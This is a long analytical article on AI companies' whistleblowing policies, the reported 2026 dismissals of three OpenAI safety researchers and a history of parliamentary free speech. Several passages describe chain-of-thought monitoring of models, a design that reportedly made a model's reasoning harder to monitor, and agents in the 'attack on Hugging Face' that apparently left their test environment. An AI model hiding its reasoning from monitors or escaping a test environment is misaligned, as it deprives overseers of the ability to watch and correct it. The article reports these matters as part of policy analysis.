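To act in *good faith*, she must reasonably believe that misconduct may have occurred or that a safety concern "needs to be further addressed". She can be wrong, as long as she does not say things she knows to be false or misleading. Her position is less clear if management has listened to her, disagreed and moved on. The policy asks employees who dislike a decision to consider whether it rested on good intent, sound reasoning and real debate. If so, it says, "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong".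 If she keeps objecting, OpenAI decides whether she can still reasonably believe that the concern needs more attention.

The ban on *retaliation* is broad too. It covers dismissal, demotion and subtler treatment such as deliberately isolating someone. It does not cover "honest feedback or performance management". Some exception is necessary, since otherwise an employee about to be fired for bad work could protect himself by filing a report. But this one could cover a poor appraisal, which was a common form of reprisal in the survey of federal employees. It is also unclear whether "honest" describes both feedback and performance management or only feedback. Even if it describes both, the company is the first to decide whether itacted honestly.

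The document's strongest clause covers reports to outside authorities. Staff are "always free" to report to a regulator, the police, Congress or California's Attorney General, and they don't have to tell OpenAI first.

OpenAI's policy lists "unauthorized disclosure to third parties, including media leaks" as misconduct involving confidential information. It also lists taking documents outside OpenAI's computer systems as a form of theft, "unless protected by law". An engineer who wants to show a regulator a test log therefore has to work out whether the law protects her before she copies it.

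The European appendix is more generous because EU law gives staff more protection. It acknowledges that the law may protect staff who go public if an earlier report got no proper response, if the danger is imminent, or if they reasonably fear that an authority would expose them to retaliation or that someone would destroy the evidence. The law might therefore protect an OpenAI engineer in Dublin for a conversation with a reporter that the policy would treat as misconduct in San Francisco.

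OpenAI has described this part of its policy too favourably. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, surveys AI companies about their protections. One question asks whether a company protects disclosures to outsiders such as regulators, accredited journalists and civil-society groups when internal channels fail. According to the institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), OpenAI answered "Full" but added a note that mentioned only government agencies. The policy also covers only government agencies, but OpenAI gave the same answer in 2026.

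### A review that is not an investigation

OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents, interviews people and takes the findings to the appropriate manager. The person who made the report should get an update within 30 days. If the report was about retaliation or harassment, the company may follow up with them again 30 to 45 days after closing the case.

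When staff raise a safety concern at OpenAI, the Compliance team conducts a review, which the company says is not a formal investigation. The team consults experts and tries to establish whether the right people are making the relevant decision with enough information. It may close the matter because the decision had "appropriate stakeholder involvement", or pass it to senior leaders, the company's Safety Advisory Group or the board's safety committee. OpenAI sets no deadlines in the section on safety concerns and promises only that Compliance will follow up and report when the review has ended.

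There is a reasonable case for treating the two differently. Many safety disputes are disagreements of judgement in which nobody has done wrong, and a formal investigation might make colleagues more guarded with one another. It also makes sense to ask whether the decision maker had the facts, since a company can consider a warning properly and still reject it. The procedure is less suitable when the engineer complains that an executive heard the warning and went ahead for commercial reasons. Because the executive had the facts and was the right person to decide, Compliance could close the case without considering whether the launch was safe.

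OpenAI only partly meets the requests in the Right to Warn letter. It has mostly given up non-disparagement agreements, though it still has some mutual ones. Reports to its anonymous Integrity Line go to the Compliance team, not directly to the board or to an independent organisation. Outside the EU, its policy doesn't protect staff who criticise the company in public or publish confidential information as a last resort.

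### Anthropic's narrower policy

Anthropic published its whistleblowing policy in December 2025, before any comparable scandal had forced it to. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports AI company employees who want to raise concerns, called the policy partial in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025). The policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Other policies, which only staff can read, cover breaches of the law and other misconduct.

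If an engineer at Anthropic reports that her tests were too short, the published policy covers her only if the RSP required longer ones. Otherwise she depends on the internal policy, which Anthropic told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 covers credible safety concerns even when no specific rule was broken. She can check the internal policy, but an outsider or someone considering a job there cannot. OpenAI's published definition would cover her whether or not a rule required longer tests.

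A February 2026 revision to the published policy lets employees inquire informally about possible breaches before they have to make an accusation. This is useful because the federal employees' most common worry was whether they had enough proof.

Anonymous reports at Anthropic go through NAVEX, an outside company's reporting system. In the 2025 version AIWI described, reports about whether the company was following its Responsible Scaling Policy then went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who at that time was Jared Kaplan, a founder and senior executive. A report about Kaplan himself would go to Anthropic's president, who is also a founder and executive. OpenAI sends reports to a compliance department instead, although AIWI doubts how independent that department is.

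Anthropic says it considers internal reports of RSP breaches legally protected, which is an unusually strong statement on retaliation. AIWI could not tell which law this was based on and said it would ask. If the statement only describes existing law, it gives employees no new rights. If it goes further, its legal force depends on whether a court would treat it as a promise.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's policy full marks for listing the reprisals it forbids, protecting honest mistakes and explaining how to report to outside authorities. The policy gets no marks for protecting disclosures to the public, or for committing to acknowledge reports within a week and give feedback within three months. It therefore has much the same gap as OpenAI's policy on disclosures to the press, and it sets fewer deadlines than OpenAI's. Anthropic had also used non-disparagement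 clauses in severance agreements, which it publicly renounced in July 2024.

Anthropic was the first frontier developer to publicly promise to monitor how well its reporting system works, with internal and external reviews. AIWI welcomed this but would like to see figures, such as the number of reports, the share that are anonymous and the number of people who suffer retaliation.

### What Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI publish

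Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy of its own. Google's code of conduct explains where employees can take concerns and forbids retaliation against both permanent staff and contractors, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). The details are in internal policies that outsiders cannot read. In response to the institute's survey, Google said these policies protect disclosures to people outside the company in every situation listed, and that staff can go to regulators if the company misses its own deadlines. If that is accurate, Google has promised its staff more than OpenAI has.

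Meta publishes its code of conduct and harassment policy, but only staff can see its Whistleblower and Complaint Policy. It is also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic risks and breaches of its AI safety framework. Every report would eventually go to a group that includes the Chief AI Officer, who might well have approved the project in question.

Meta still enforces a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. According to the Future of Life Institute, Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily. The case gives AI researchers at Meta reason to read their own contracts carefully, although her book is not about AI safety.

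Microsoft publishes a company-wide code of conduct that bans retaliation. The institute did not grade Microsoft, but lists it with Volkswagen and Siemens among large companies that are open about their reporting systems and publish annual whistleblowing statistics. None of the AI developers it grades does this, but Microsoft's example makes it hard to argue that such figures are too sensitive for a technology company to release.

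xAI has published little more than a sentence. It states that employees have protections for raising concerns with government agencies about "imminent threats to public safety". An employee worried about a danger a year away would get little comfort from that. In its 2025 survey answers, xAI said that its internal policy covered violations of the law, set no deadlines and did not name any specific form of retaliation that it prohibited. It did not answer the 2026 survey.

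### How outside groups rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored nine companies' policies on 29 items, drawn mostly from international standards for whistleblowing systems.

| Company | What outsiders can read | Score out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A policy on breaches of the RSP | 5.7 |
| Google DeepMind | Google's code of conduct | 5.6 |
| OpenAI | The whole Raising Concerns Policy | 5.4 |
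| Meta | A code of conduct and a harassment policy | 4.7 |
| xAI | A short statement | 1.0 |

Google scores higher than OpenAI although it publishes far less, because the institute also gave credit for companies' answers to its survey. An unpublished policy can therefore earn points on the company's own description, which outsiders can't check against the text. The differences among the top three are too small to mean much, and some of the underlying scores look wrong. OpenAI gets zero for anonymous two-way communication although, according to its policy, the Integrity Line provides it. Google gets zero for acknowledging reports within seven days, though it had told the institute that it did so.

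The low scores are more informative where all nine companies share them. None received any marks for measuring how well its system for raising concerns works, for outside certification, or for monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. Meta was the only company to score anything in the governance and quality control category, and its marks were for training.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls OpenAI's revised policy the most comprehensive that any frontier developer has published, and finds that it wholly or partly addresses eight of AIWI's thirteen recommendations. AIWI had sent those recommendations to OpenAI, which replied that a revision was already under way. The gaps AIWI still finds include the lack of an appeal process and of a separate process for complaints about senior leaders. The Future of Life Institute gives OpenAI 10 out of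 10 on complaints about senior leaders, but AIWI's reading is closer to the text of the policy, which sets out no separate process for them.

AIWI praises OpenAI for its deadlines without mentioning that they appear in its misconduct procedure. An employee who reports a safety concern may be waiting for an update that the policy does not guarantee.

AIWI also advises employees to see an independent lawyer before they report anything serious internally. It cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. People who had reported internally first accounted for 75 per cent of successful cases but 95 per cent of documented retaliation cases. If the two groups were comparable, reporting internally first would multiply the risk of retaliation by about six, but they are not strictly comparable, since one figure covers only successful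 cases. A higher risk would still make sense, because a company can hardly punish someone for a report it doesn't know about.

### The companies' case for limits

When OpenAI released its revised policy, it distinguished between raising concerns and revealing trade secrets (OpenAI, 2026). It argued that confidentiality agreements still forbid staff to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, because its technology matters to US national security. The Information reports that several AI companies, OpenAI and Anthropic among them, have lobbied against legislation that included protection for whistleblowers, on the ground that trade secrets might get out. However, Anthropic supported California's 2025 law.

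This case is partly right. A log of a model breaking into a computer network could help someone do the same, and a leaked copy of the model would be worse. Even the Right to Warn signatories accepted that public criticism should protect trade secrets. An engineer can often make her point without revealing any of this, for instance by telling people that the company ran only two of the five tests it had promised. But if the company denies it, she needs the log to prove she is right.

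OpenAI allows staff to report in confidence to a government agency. That would solve much of this problem, but only if an agency has the authority and expertise to act on a danger that may not break any law.

Executives also worry that staff could release secrets and call it whistleblowing, or that the company could become impossible to run, and Transformer thinks they are right to. These risks are a good reason not to let every objector block a launch, but a poor reason to let the people an engineer has criticised decide whether she acted in good faith.

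Neither argument justifies keeping the policy secret. OpenAI's thirteen-page policy contains definitions and telephone-tree details, but nothing about how to build a model. One AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign to get companies to publish information about their reporting systems. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, declined to name the company because he was still trying to work with it.

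### Who can change the rules

OpenAI's policy has no clause on who may amend it, how much notice of changes staff must get or whether it forms part of their contracts. The company improved the policy when it replaced the 2024 version, and it could weaken the current version in the same way.

The RSP determines what counts as a breach, so Anthropic can change what its staff may report by revising the RSP, without changing the reporting policy. It introduced three new versions of the RSP between 29 April and 8 July 2026. Earlier, in version 3.0, it had weakened its commitment to pause development, as several competitors did with theirs. An employee who thought in 2025 that the company was breaking that commitment could have reported it under the reporting policy, but the same conduct might comply with the RSP now.

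Under version 2 of Anthropic's RSP, from 2024, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes to the policy, and the board approved them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic also publishes a marked-up copy of each revision, so employees and outsiders can see what it has removed. Outsiders could not see what Google, Meta or xAI had removed from their internal policies.

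### Would a court enforce a policy?

AIWI says that an internal policy creates no enforceable rights unless it does so explicitly and the employment contract does not cancel them. Contracts at US technology companies usually state that employment is at will. California courts can infer a promise of job security from an employer's policies and conduct, but the Supreme Court of California noted in *Guz v. Bechtel National* (2000) that most courts would not do so if the employee had signed a written at-will agreement. An engineer could argue that a ban on retaliation rules out only one reason for dismissing her and otherwise leaves her employment at will. She might win, but she could not count on it when deciding whether to speak.

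Even if she persuades a court that the policy was part of her contract, the company may still be able to end it because of a case involving Pacific Bell, a telephone company. In 1986 Pacific Bell told its managers that if it eliminated their jobs, it would retrain them and find them other jobs. It promised to keep this policy as long as no change materially altered its business plan. In October 1991 it announced that the policy would end the following April, and sixty former managers later sued.

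In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the Supreme Court of California assumed that the policy had become part of the managers' contracts and that the change in the business plan had not happened, but held that Pacific Bell could still end the policy. An employer may end a policy of indefinite duration if it has kept the policy for a reasonable time, gives reasonable notice and does not interfere with benefits that employees have already earned. The managers who stayed had accepted the new terms by continuing to work. Chief Justice Ronald George dissented, arguing that Pacific Bell should have to keep its promise until the event it had named occurred.

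The managers had a stronger promise than OpenAI's staff do, since Pacific Bell had at least stated how long the policy would last. But under the decision, if a speak-up policy is a contract, the company cannot cancel it the same day an engineer embarrasses an executive. Suppose it announces in September that its ban on retaliation will end in March. If it fires her in February for a warning she gave that month, it has broken the contract, and she can claim damages. If it waits until April to fire her for the same warning, she could argue that she earned her protection when she spoke. *Asmus* was about job security and does not settle whether that argument would succeed.

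A company's policy can help an employee even if it isn't a contract. If she sues under a statute, and the company ignored its own procedures when it dismissed her, a court may treat this as evidence that the stated reason was a pretext.

However, a company would rarely need to amend its policy to remove a critic. It can classify her low rating as performance management, or her conversation with an outside researcher as an unauthorised disclosure, without having to give notice. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports that the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 say something similar happened to them, which the company denies.

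## Dismissals of AI company staff who had raised safety concerns

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had worked on AI safety for years before OpenAI hired them, and together they had started a cross-industry paper on *chain-of-thought monitorability*. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. A person or another program can read it for signs that the model is about to do something it shouldn't. Monitorability is how much this reading reveals. A design that makes a model perform better may also make its reasoning harder to follow.

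At OpenAI, Korbak co-wrote the company's safety strategy and investigated why monitorability had fallen in its Astra models. He was also METR's technical contact during its study of the attack on Hugging Face. Balesni worked on that investigation too, and was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models monitorable. Wang co-led the company's work on *safety cases*, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. She coined the term "pacing" for slowing frontier development so that safety work can catch up. In September 2026, all three posted on X in favour of pacing or about safety concerns, according to a CNBC report cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

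### The leak inquiry

On 1 September The Information published an article about the technique behind Astra, which reportedly improved the model's performance while making its reasoning less visible. OpenAI treated the article as a possible leak. That month its security staff called the three researchers into meetings and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. This account comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as retold in Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). The company suspected the researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, who then worked at Redwood Research. It reportedly found that their chats with him were set to delete automatically.

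The *Journal* reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures", but did not say what the information was.

The three describe being given different reasons. Korbak says OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. In a post that NPR quoted, he said that nobody had explained what he had said or when, and that the company had put nothing in writing. Balesni says his exit call was about "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", with the implication that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says the company fired her for opening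 an executive's email.

### The letter of 8 October

A week after the news broke, Korbak, Wang and Balesni published a four-page letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, addressed to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, its Safety Advisory Group and its Mission Advisory Council. They deny that they were The Information's source and say they do not know who was. They add that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that are hard to monitor.

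They do not deny talking to outsiders, but say that doing so was part of their jobs and that they followed the rules in place at the time. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, so OpenAI was writing its policies as the work went on, and Korbak says he tried to follow them. Balesni says he removed sensitive details before sharing anything, kept his managers informed and coordinated with executives and board members.

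Wang accepts that she opened a sensitive email but says it was an accident. OpenAI had given her access to the executive's inbox to help with recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but it did not, and the executive's messages continued to appear among her own. She says she told the executive within minutes of opening the email. Her case involves no outside organisation, and a reader could believe either her account or Korbak's and still be unsure about the other.

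The letter also mentions a rumour inside OpenAI about a shared board-level memo. The three say nobody at the company asked them about it, so they had no chance to answer.

They asked OpenAI to keep Sam Altman's 12 September promise to give independent evaluators continuing access much like an employee's, and not to go ahead with developments that make frontier models harder to monitor. They also asked it to reaffirm that staff may raise concerns and to set out clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. This last request fits their complaint that behaviour the company had treated as normal one month had become grounds for dismissal the next. They said their former colleagues were now afraid, and Balesni called the firings "pretextual".

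### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI responded with an internal memo, which it later gave to reporters, and a public statement on 9 October. In both, it denied that the dismissals were related to raising concerns. In the memo, an unnamed research leader praised the three researchers' work and strongly agreed with their recommendations. According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said in its statement that an investigation had found a breach of trust that went beyond what the three had disclosed. It added that it was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

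OpenAI told reporters that it had found a "pattern of misconduct". It said the three had broken policy more than once and that the violations went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluation group. When TechCrunch asked which policies they had broken, the company did not answer directly, according to Bot Mutiny. METR declined to comment.

Korbak says his contact with METR was the only reason he was given, but OpenAI says there was more to the decision. Both could be true if the manager who dismissed him gave only part of the reason. Managers often say little in such meetings, sometimes on a lawyer's advice. But an employee cannot rebut reasons he was not given, and OpenAI has not published the rest.

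OpenAI may have decent reasons for its silence. If the three passed on a design secret, a detailed public accusation could reveal more of it. The company may also want to protect the executive whose email Wang opened, or avoid statements that could later be used against it in court. None of these reasons would stop it from giving each researcher a confidential written account of the allegations.

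### Congress asks questions

On 29 October twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman about the dismissals. They asked him to promise not to fire staff who share safety information, and to keep a pause on OpenAI's most capable models until there is independent oversight. They also asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified firing them. Their letter contained eleven sets of questions, which they wanted answered by 13 November, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*.

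The lawmakers called the three "apparent whistleblowers". The term is awkward here because a whistleblower normally admits to disclosing something and says it was justified, while Korbak and Balesni say they disclosed nothing confidential. If they are right, their talks with METR were ordinary work that OpenAI later punished, and a law protecting disclosures might not cover them.

The letter can embarrass OpenAI, but it has no power to reinstate anyone. Its questions are still the right ones because they are about the details that the company's statements left out.

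### Aschenbrenner, Beiermeister and Kim

OpenAI had already fired two safety researchers over alleged leaks in April 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner was on its Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than people. Pavel Izmailov worked on AI reasoning and had spent some time on safety. The dismissals followed an internal investigation, and Silicon UK noted that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

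Aschenbrenner gave his side that June in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its secrets, and that the company gave him a formal warning after he shared it with members of the board. The alleged leak was a separate document, a set of ideas about preparing for advanced AI, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment. He said he had checked it for sensitive material first and that colleagues often asked outsiders for comments. He also said the company told him the security memo was the reason he was being fired and not just warned. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his dismissal. The blogger thezvi's caution in *OpenAI #8*, that the story was accurate "at least according to Leopold", still applies.

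A third explanation is factional conflict. Aschenbrenner was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, and The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* describes the firings as following an internal power struggle. Court fools usually had no faction, but an employee who has one may suffer for it, and it is hard for outsiders to tell whether he was dismissed for his warnings or his alliances.

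In February 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, an executive responsible for product policy, after she opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica. According to the radio station KFGO, OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexually discriminating against a male colleague, an allegation she called "absolutely false". The company also said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised.

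Confidentiality rules played no part in that dispute. An employer has to take a discrimination complaint seriously even when the accused is an inconvenient critic, and it cannot publish its evidence without exposing the colleague who complained. That colleague may have acted independently of anyone who wanted the erotica plan to go ahead. It would help to know when he complained, who investigated, and what happened to other executives after similar findings.

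| | Concern | Employer's stated ground | Timing | Who judged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak, Wang and Balesni | Loss of monitorability; the pace of development | Mishandling sensitive information | Reported 1 October 2026, after a leak in early September and their own public posts that month | OpenAI |
| Aschenbrenner | Weak security against spies | Leaking confidential information | April 2024, after he took a security memo to the board | OpenAI |
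| Beiermeister | AI erotica on ChatGPT | Sexual discrimination | Reported February 2026, before the planned release | OpenAI |

In all three disputes, the employer investigated the employee and then decided what the investigation had shown.

Devin Kim sued xAI in June 2026, so that dispute could end differently from the ones at OpenAI. A complaint is only one side's account. But if a lawsuit like this survives its early stages, the former employee can demand internal emails, find out how the company treated other staff and have managers questioned under oath. The disputes at OpenAI lack that kind of evidence. If an employment contract requires private arbitration, an arbitrator may see the evidence but the public probably won't.

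### Why the cause is hard to establish

When Charles I dismissed his jester, Archibald Armstrong, the council's order gave scandalous words as the reason, so nobody had to argue about the cause. A modern employer seldom announces that it is punishing dissent, because doing so would frighten other staff, attract bad publicity and perhaps break the law. Employers will therefore issue much the same statement whether or not they are punishing dissent, and OpenAI's denial is what one would expect in either case.

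The fired employee's statement does not settle why they were dismissed either. Employees have reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them. They may also sincerely misjudge the cause, since they know what they warned about but not what the investigators found.

Both sides can be right about the facts. Suppose twenty engineers at a company have each sent an unapproved document to an outside researcher. Nineteen receive a written warning, but the twentieth, who had embarrassed an executive at a launch meeting, is fired. She did break the rule, as the company says, but she would still have her job if she had kept quiet at the meeting. Aschenbrenner's account is similar. He denies that his document was confidential, but even if it was, he says his security memo was the reason he was fired rather than warned. How the law treats such mixed motives depends on the statute.

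Vague rules make such cases more likely. A ban on giving a named file to anyone outside the company is easy to follow and check, but a ban on mishandling "sensitive information" depends on what counts as sensitive. Similarly, people could disagree about who had authorised what under OpenAI's policy on unauthorised disclosures. Safety staff are particularly at risk because their work may require them to talk to outside evaluators several times a week. If nobody has written down what they may say, almost any long conversation could contain a breach, which their manager can overlook while relations are good and raise once they sour.

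This gives an employer power over its staff that it may never have sought. It also harms safety in practice, because an engineer who cannot tell which conversations are permitted will probably cut back on all of them, including the ones the company wants her to have.

### Signs of a pretext

An outside reviewer with access to OpenAI's files would look first for a specific act that broke a specific rule. The case for a genuine breach would be strong if the company could show that Balesni had sent Greenblatt a description of Astra's design on a certain day, after being told not to, but weak if the files contained only general complaints that he talked to outsiders too much. The self-deleting messages make this harder to judge, because someone might use them either to pass on secrets or to protect their privacy, and the lost messages could have proved a leak or cleared the researchers.

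The reviewer would also want to know when the rule took effect. Korbak's defence is that the policies were unfinished while he was working under them. If the company wrote the relevant policy, or only told him about it, after his conversations with METR, he could not have followed it. An email from August reminding him to clear every message with the legal department would badly damage his defence.

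Comparisons with colleagues are often the most useful evidence. Other OpenAI staff must have dealt with METR during the investigation, and some of them presumably used Signal. If several had shared similar material and kept their jobs, OpenAI would need to explain the difference. Similarly, if Wang's employer reprimands most people who open a misdirected email, it would need to explain why it dismissed the one who coined a slogan for slowing the company down. But if it has dismissed everyone who read an executive's private messages, her views on pacing probably had little to do with her dismissal.

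An employer that searches its critics' phones will find more breaches among them, even if everyone else breaks the rules just as often. But investigators had an innocent reason to start with these three. The leaked article was about monitorability, their specialty, and they were in regular contact with outside experts on the subject.

The three posted about safety in September, the same month OpenAI was hunting for a leak, so a dismissal around 1 October is consistent with both explanations. OpenAI can point out that it hired them after they had started a paper on monitorability, which would be odd if it could not tolerate their opinions. The three could reply that these opinions became a bigger problem for the company once it had a valuable new model that was harder to monitor.

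A change in the stated reason would also count against an employer, particularly if new grounds appeared only after the old ones had been challenged. OpenAI's description of its reason has not changed since 1 October, but it has been too general to test. Forlini found that the company did not link the firings to METR in its statement to Fortune. That is hard to reconcile with what Korbak says he was told, and a written record of his dismissal could settle the matter.

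Nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the public evidence whether it fired the three for dissent, a serious breach, or both. If Korbak's account is accurate, the company didn't give him specifics, which was wrong whatever the reason for the firings. Without specifics, a fair dismissal looks unfair to remaining staff.

### Why some secrecy is reasonable

An AI company has good grounds to investigate leaks because it needs to protect its trade secrets, and a rival that copied a model's design might not copy its safeguards. A few weeks before the dismissals became public, police arrested an OpenAI engineer for allegedly bugging a room where executives held sensitive meetings, according to Free Press Journal. The accusation has no known connection with the three researchers, but it would have made any security department more suspicious of everyone.

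Aschenbrenner himself warned that OpenAI guarded its secrets poorly. Safety researchers also need confidentiality for their work. A company is unlikely to let METR read its internal logs if it expects them to appear in the press, and rivals will not discuss joint limits on dangerous designs if one of them leaks the conversation. Korbak and colleagues similarly say that the leak to The Information set back their project.

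Employees also cannot decide for themselves what is safe to share. Balesni says he removed the sensitive details from his material, and he may have done it well. But a researcher who knows one part of a model may not realise what a competitor could learn by combining a harmless-looking fact with others. The company therefore has to be able to set the limits, but that does not by itself justify setting them after the conversation has taken place.

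A workable rule would specify whom staff may contact, what kinds of material need approval, and who can approve it within a day or two. Korbak could then have shown an approval, or OpenAI could have pointed to the lack of one.

### The cases that make no news

The known cases are a poor guide to how often AI companies punish dissent, because reporters have no story when a manager listens to a warning. The dismissal of a safety researcher makes national news, particularly when he has worked on an investigation that was already in the news.

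News reports will therefore probably include some real retaliation against critics, even if it is rare, and some fair dismissals that look like retaliation. According to the three researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing. If the company dismissed 1 per cent of its staff for misconduct every year, regardless of their opinions, it would fire about four of the signatories annually, and each of them could point to a recent act of public dissent. To detect retaliation, one would have to know whether critics lost their jobs more often than colleagues who did similar work and said nothing. No AI company publishes figures that would allow this comparison.

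OpenAI clearly has not dismissed everyone who disagrees with it, since it would have had to replace hundreds of people. That is some evidence of tolerance, but an employer could also discourage dissent by firing a few prominent critics and relying on the others to notice. Wang was more prominent than most. She has said the message to those who remain is that they "could be next", and her dismissal may have had that effect even if nobody at OpenAI intended it.

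Reporters also miss reprisals that never become public. An engineer who gets a bad appraisal after raising a safety concern may never tell anyone, and another may accept a settlement that requires silence. Someone who leaves quietly to protect her chances of another job won't appear on any list of whistleblowers. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements would have kept many such people from complaining in public. There could be many times more hidden reprisals than known ones, or hardly any.

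Warnings that managers overrule are just as hard to count. Months before the attack on Hugging Face, two OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move quickly so that the models could ship on time, according to the lawmakers' letter, which cites the *New York Times*. Constantin adds that OpenAI did not mention these warnings in its 31 August reply to an earlier letter from Casar. If the agents had stayed inside their test environment, the exchange would probably have remained private.

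## How free speech in Parliament ceased to depend on the king

In the disputes at OpenAI, the company wrote the rule, decided whether an employee had broken it, and imposed the punishment. English kings once had much the same power over members of the House of Commons, and lost it in 1689. The history of that change shows in unusual detail how a permission to speak became a right that the king could not take back.

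Chafee (1956), in *Three Human Rights in the Constitution of 1787*, compares medieval members of Parliament to foremen and salesmen whom the head of a business calls to his office to tell him what he wants to know. A member who strayed from the king's business might be sent to the Tower of London, just as a salesman who remarked that the dividend was too high might lose his job.

### Haxey, More and Wentworth

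In January 1397 a clerk named Thomas Haxey presented a bill to the Commons criticising the cost of Richard II's household. Richard demanded to know who had presented it. According to the *Parliament Rolls of Richard II*, the Commons handed over the bill and Haxey's name, and apologised for meddling in a matter that was the king's alone.

Parliament condemned Haxey to death as a traitor. The bishops begged for his life, making clear that they were asking a favour and had no right to it. Richard spared him "of his special grace", in the words of the record reproduced in *Thomas Haxey's Case Free Speech in Parliament*.

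Two years later Henry IV took Richard's throne and annulled the judgment against Haxey. Haxey's petition, recorded in the *Parliament Rolls of Henry IV and Henry V*, had called the judgment a violation of right and of Parliament's custom. The annulment set a useful precedent, but it came only after the king Haxey had offended lost the throne.

In the Middle Ages the Speaker, who carried the Commons' messages to the king, asked for freedom of speech only for himself. In April 1523 Thomas More, as Speaker, asked Henry VIII for freedom of speech for the members too. An editorial note in *Thomas More's "Petition for Freedom of Speech"* calls this the first such request on record. Henry later had reason to encourage debate, because he wanted the Commons' support in his quarrel with the Roman Catholic Church.

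The request for free speech became a ceremony at the opening of each Parliament. In 1559 Elizabeth I's minister replied that she was "right well content" to grant it, so long as members did not forget their duty, reverence and obedience to her. Members therefore had only conditional permission to speak freely, and the queen decided whether they had broken the conditions.

Peter Wentworth tested Parliament's freedom of speech on 8 February 1576. He complained of rumours in the House about what the queen would dislike, and of royal messages about which subjects members should avoid. Without free speech, he said, Parliament was "a very School of Flattery and Dissimulation". He thought that even a wicked proposal did some good if made openly, because others could then see what was wrong with it and prevent it. His colleagues stopped him after he said that nobody was without fault, "no not our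 Noble Queen".

The House itself imprisoned him, which D'Ewes's *Journal of the House of Commons* calls a "remarkable Imprisonment of a Member of the same by themselves". Elizabeth intervened, and the House released him after he begged her pardon.

In 1587 Wentworth gave the Speaker a list of written questions, hoping that the House would rule on its own privileges. The Speaker pocketed the list, and Wentworth was imprisoned in the Tower. The historian J. E. Neale thought the official reason may have been that Wentworth and his friends had met outside Parliament to prepare a bill on church reform, where parliamentary privilege did not protect them. If so, Elizabeth's ministers could have said, as OpenAI has, that they were not punishing anyone for raising concerns. Wentworth was later imprisoned again for planning with others to raise the question of who should succeed Elizabeth, and he died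 in the Tower.

### James I tears out a page

James I told the Commons in 1604 that their privileges came from him, and that he did not expect them to be turned against him. In reply the House drafted an *Apology*, meaning a defence, which *Records of Parliament and Taxes (1604-22)* prints. The House said that its privileges were as much an inheritance as its members' lands and goods, and that asking for them at the start of a Parliament was "an act only of manners". The Commons professed to admire James, but said they were anxious because royal power grew daily, while a subject's privileges mostly stood still and were hard to recover once lost, and because the next king might be a tyrant.

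The argument reached a crisis in 1621. James needed money to help his son-in-law, who was losing his lands in Germany, and the Commons approved a tax. They also prepared a petition asking that Prince Charles marry a Protestant, while James was negotiating for Charles to marry a Spanish princess. On 3 December James forbade them to discuss the marriage or other "mysteries of state", and added that he was free to punish members' misbehaviour during or after a Parliament.

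In his printed defense, *His Maiesties Declaration*, James argued that only people who followed the negotiations every day could judge them, and that foreign princes would not deal with a king who needed Parliament's consent. Chafee agrees that James understood foreign affairs better than the Commons, many of whose members wanted to fight everybody without raising taxes. An AI company can make a similar argument about an engineer who knows one model well but has not seen the contracts, the security reports or the rest of the tests.

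James also promised to preserve the members' lawful privileges as carefully as any king before him. But he objected to their calling these privileges an "ancient and undoubted right and inheritance", and wanted them to say they held them by the "grace and permission" of his ancestors and himself. Chafee thinks James was probably right about the history. One of James's bishops advised him to say that the privileges had begun as royal favours but now belonged to the members. This would have let both sides be right, but James ignored the advice.

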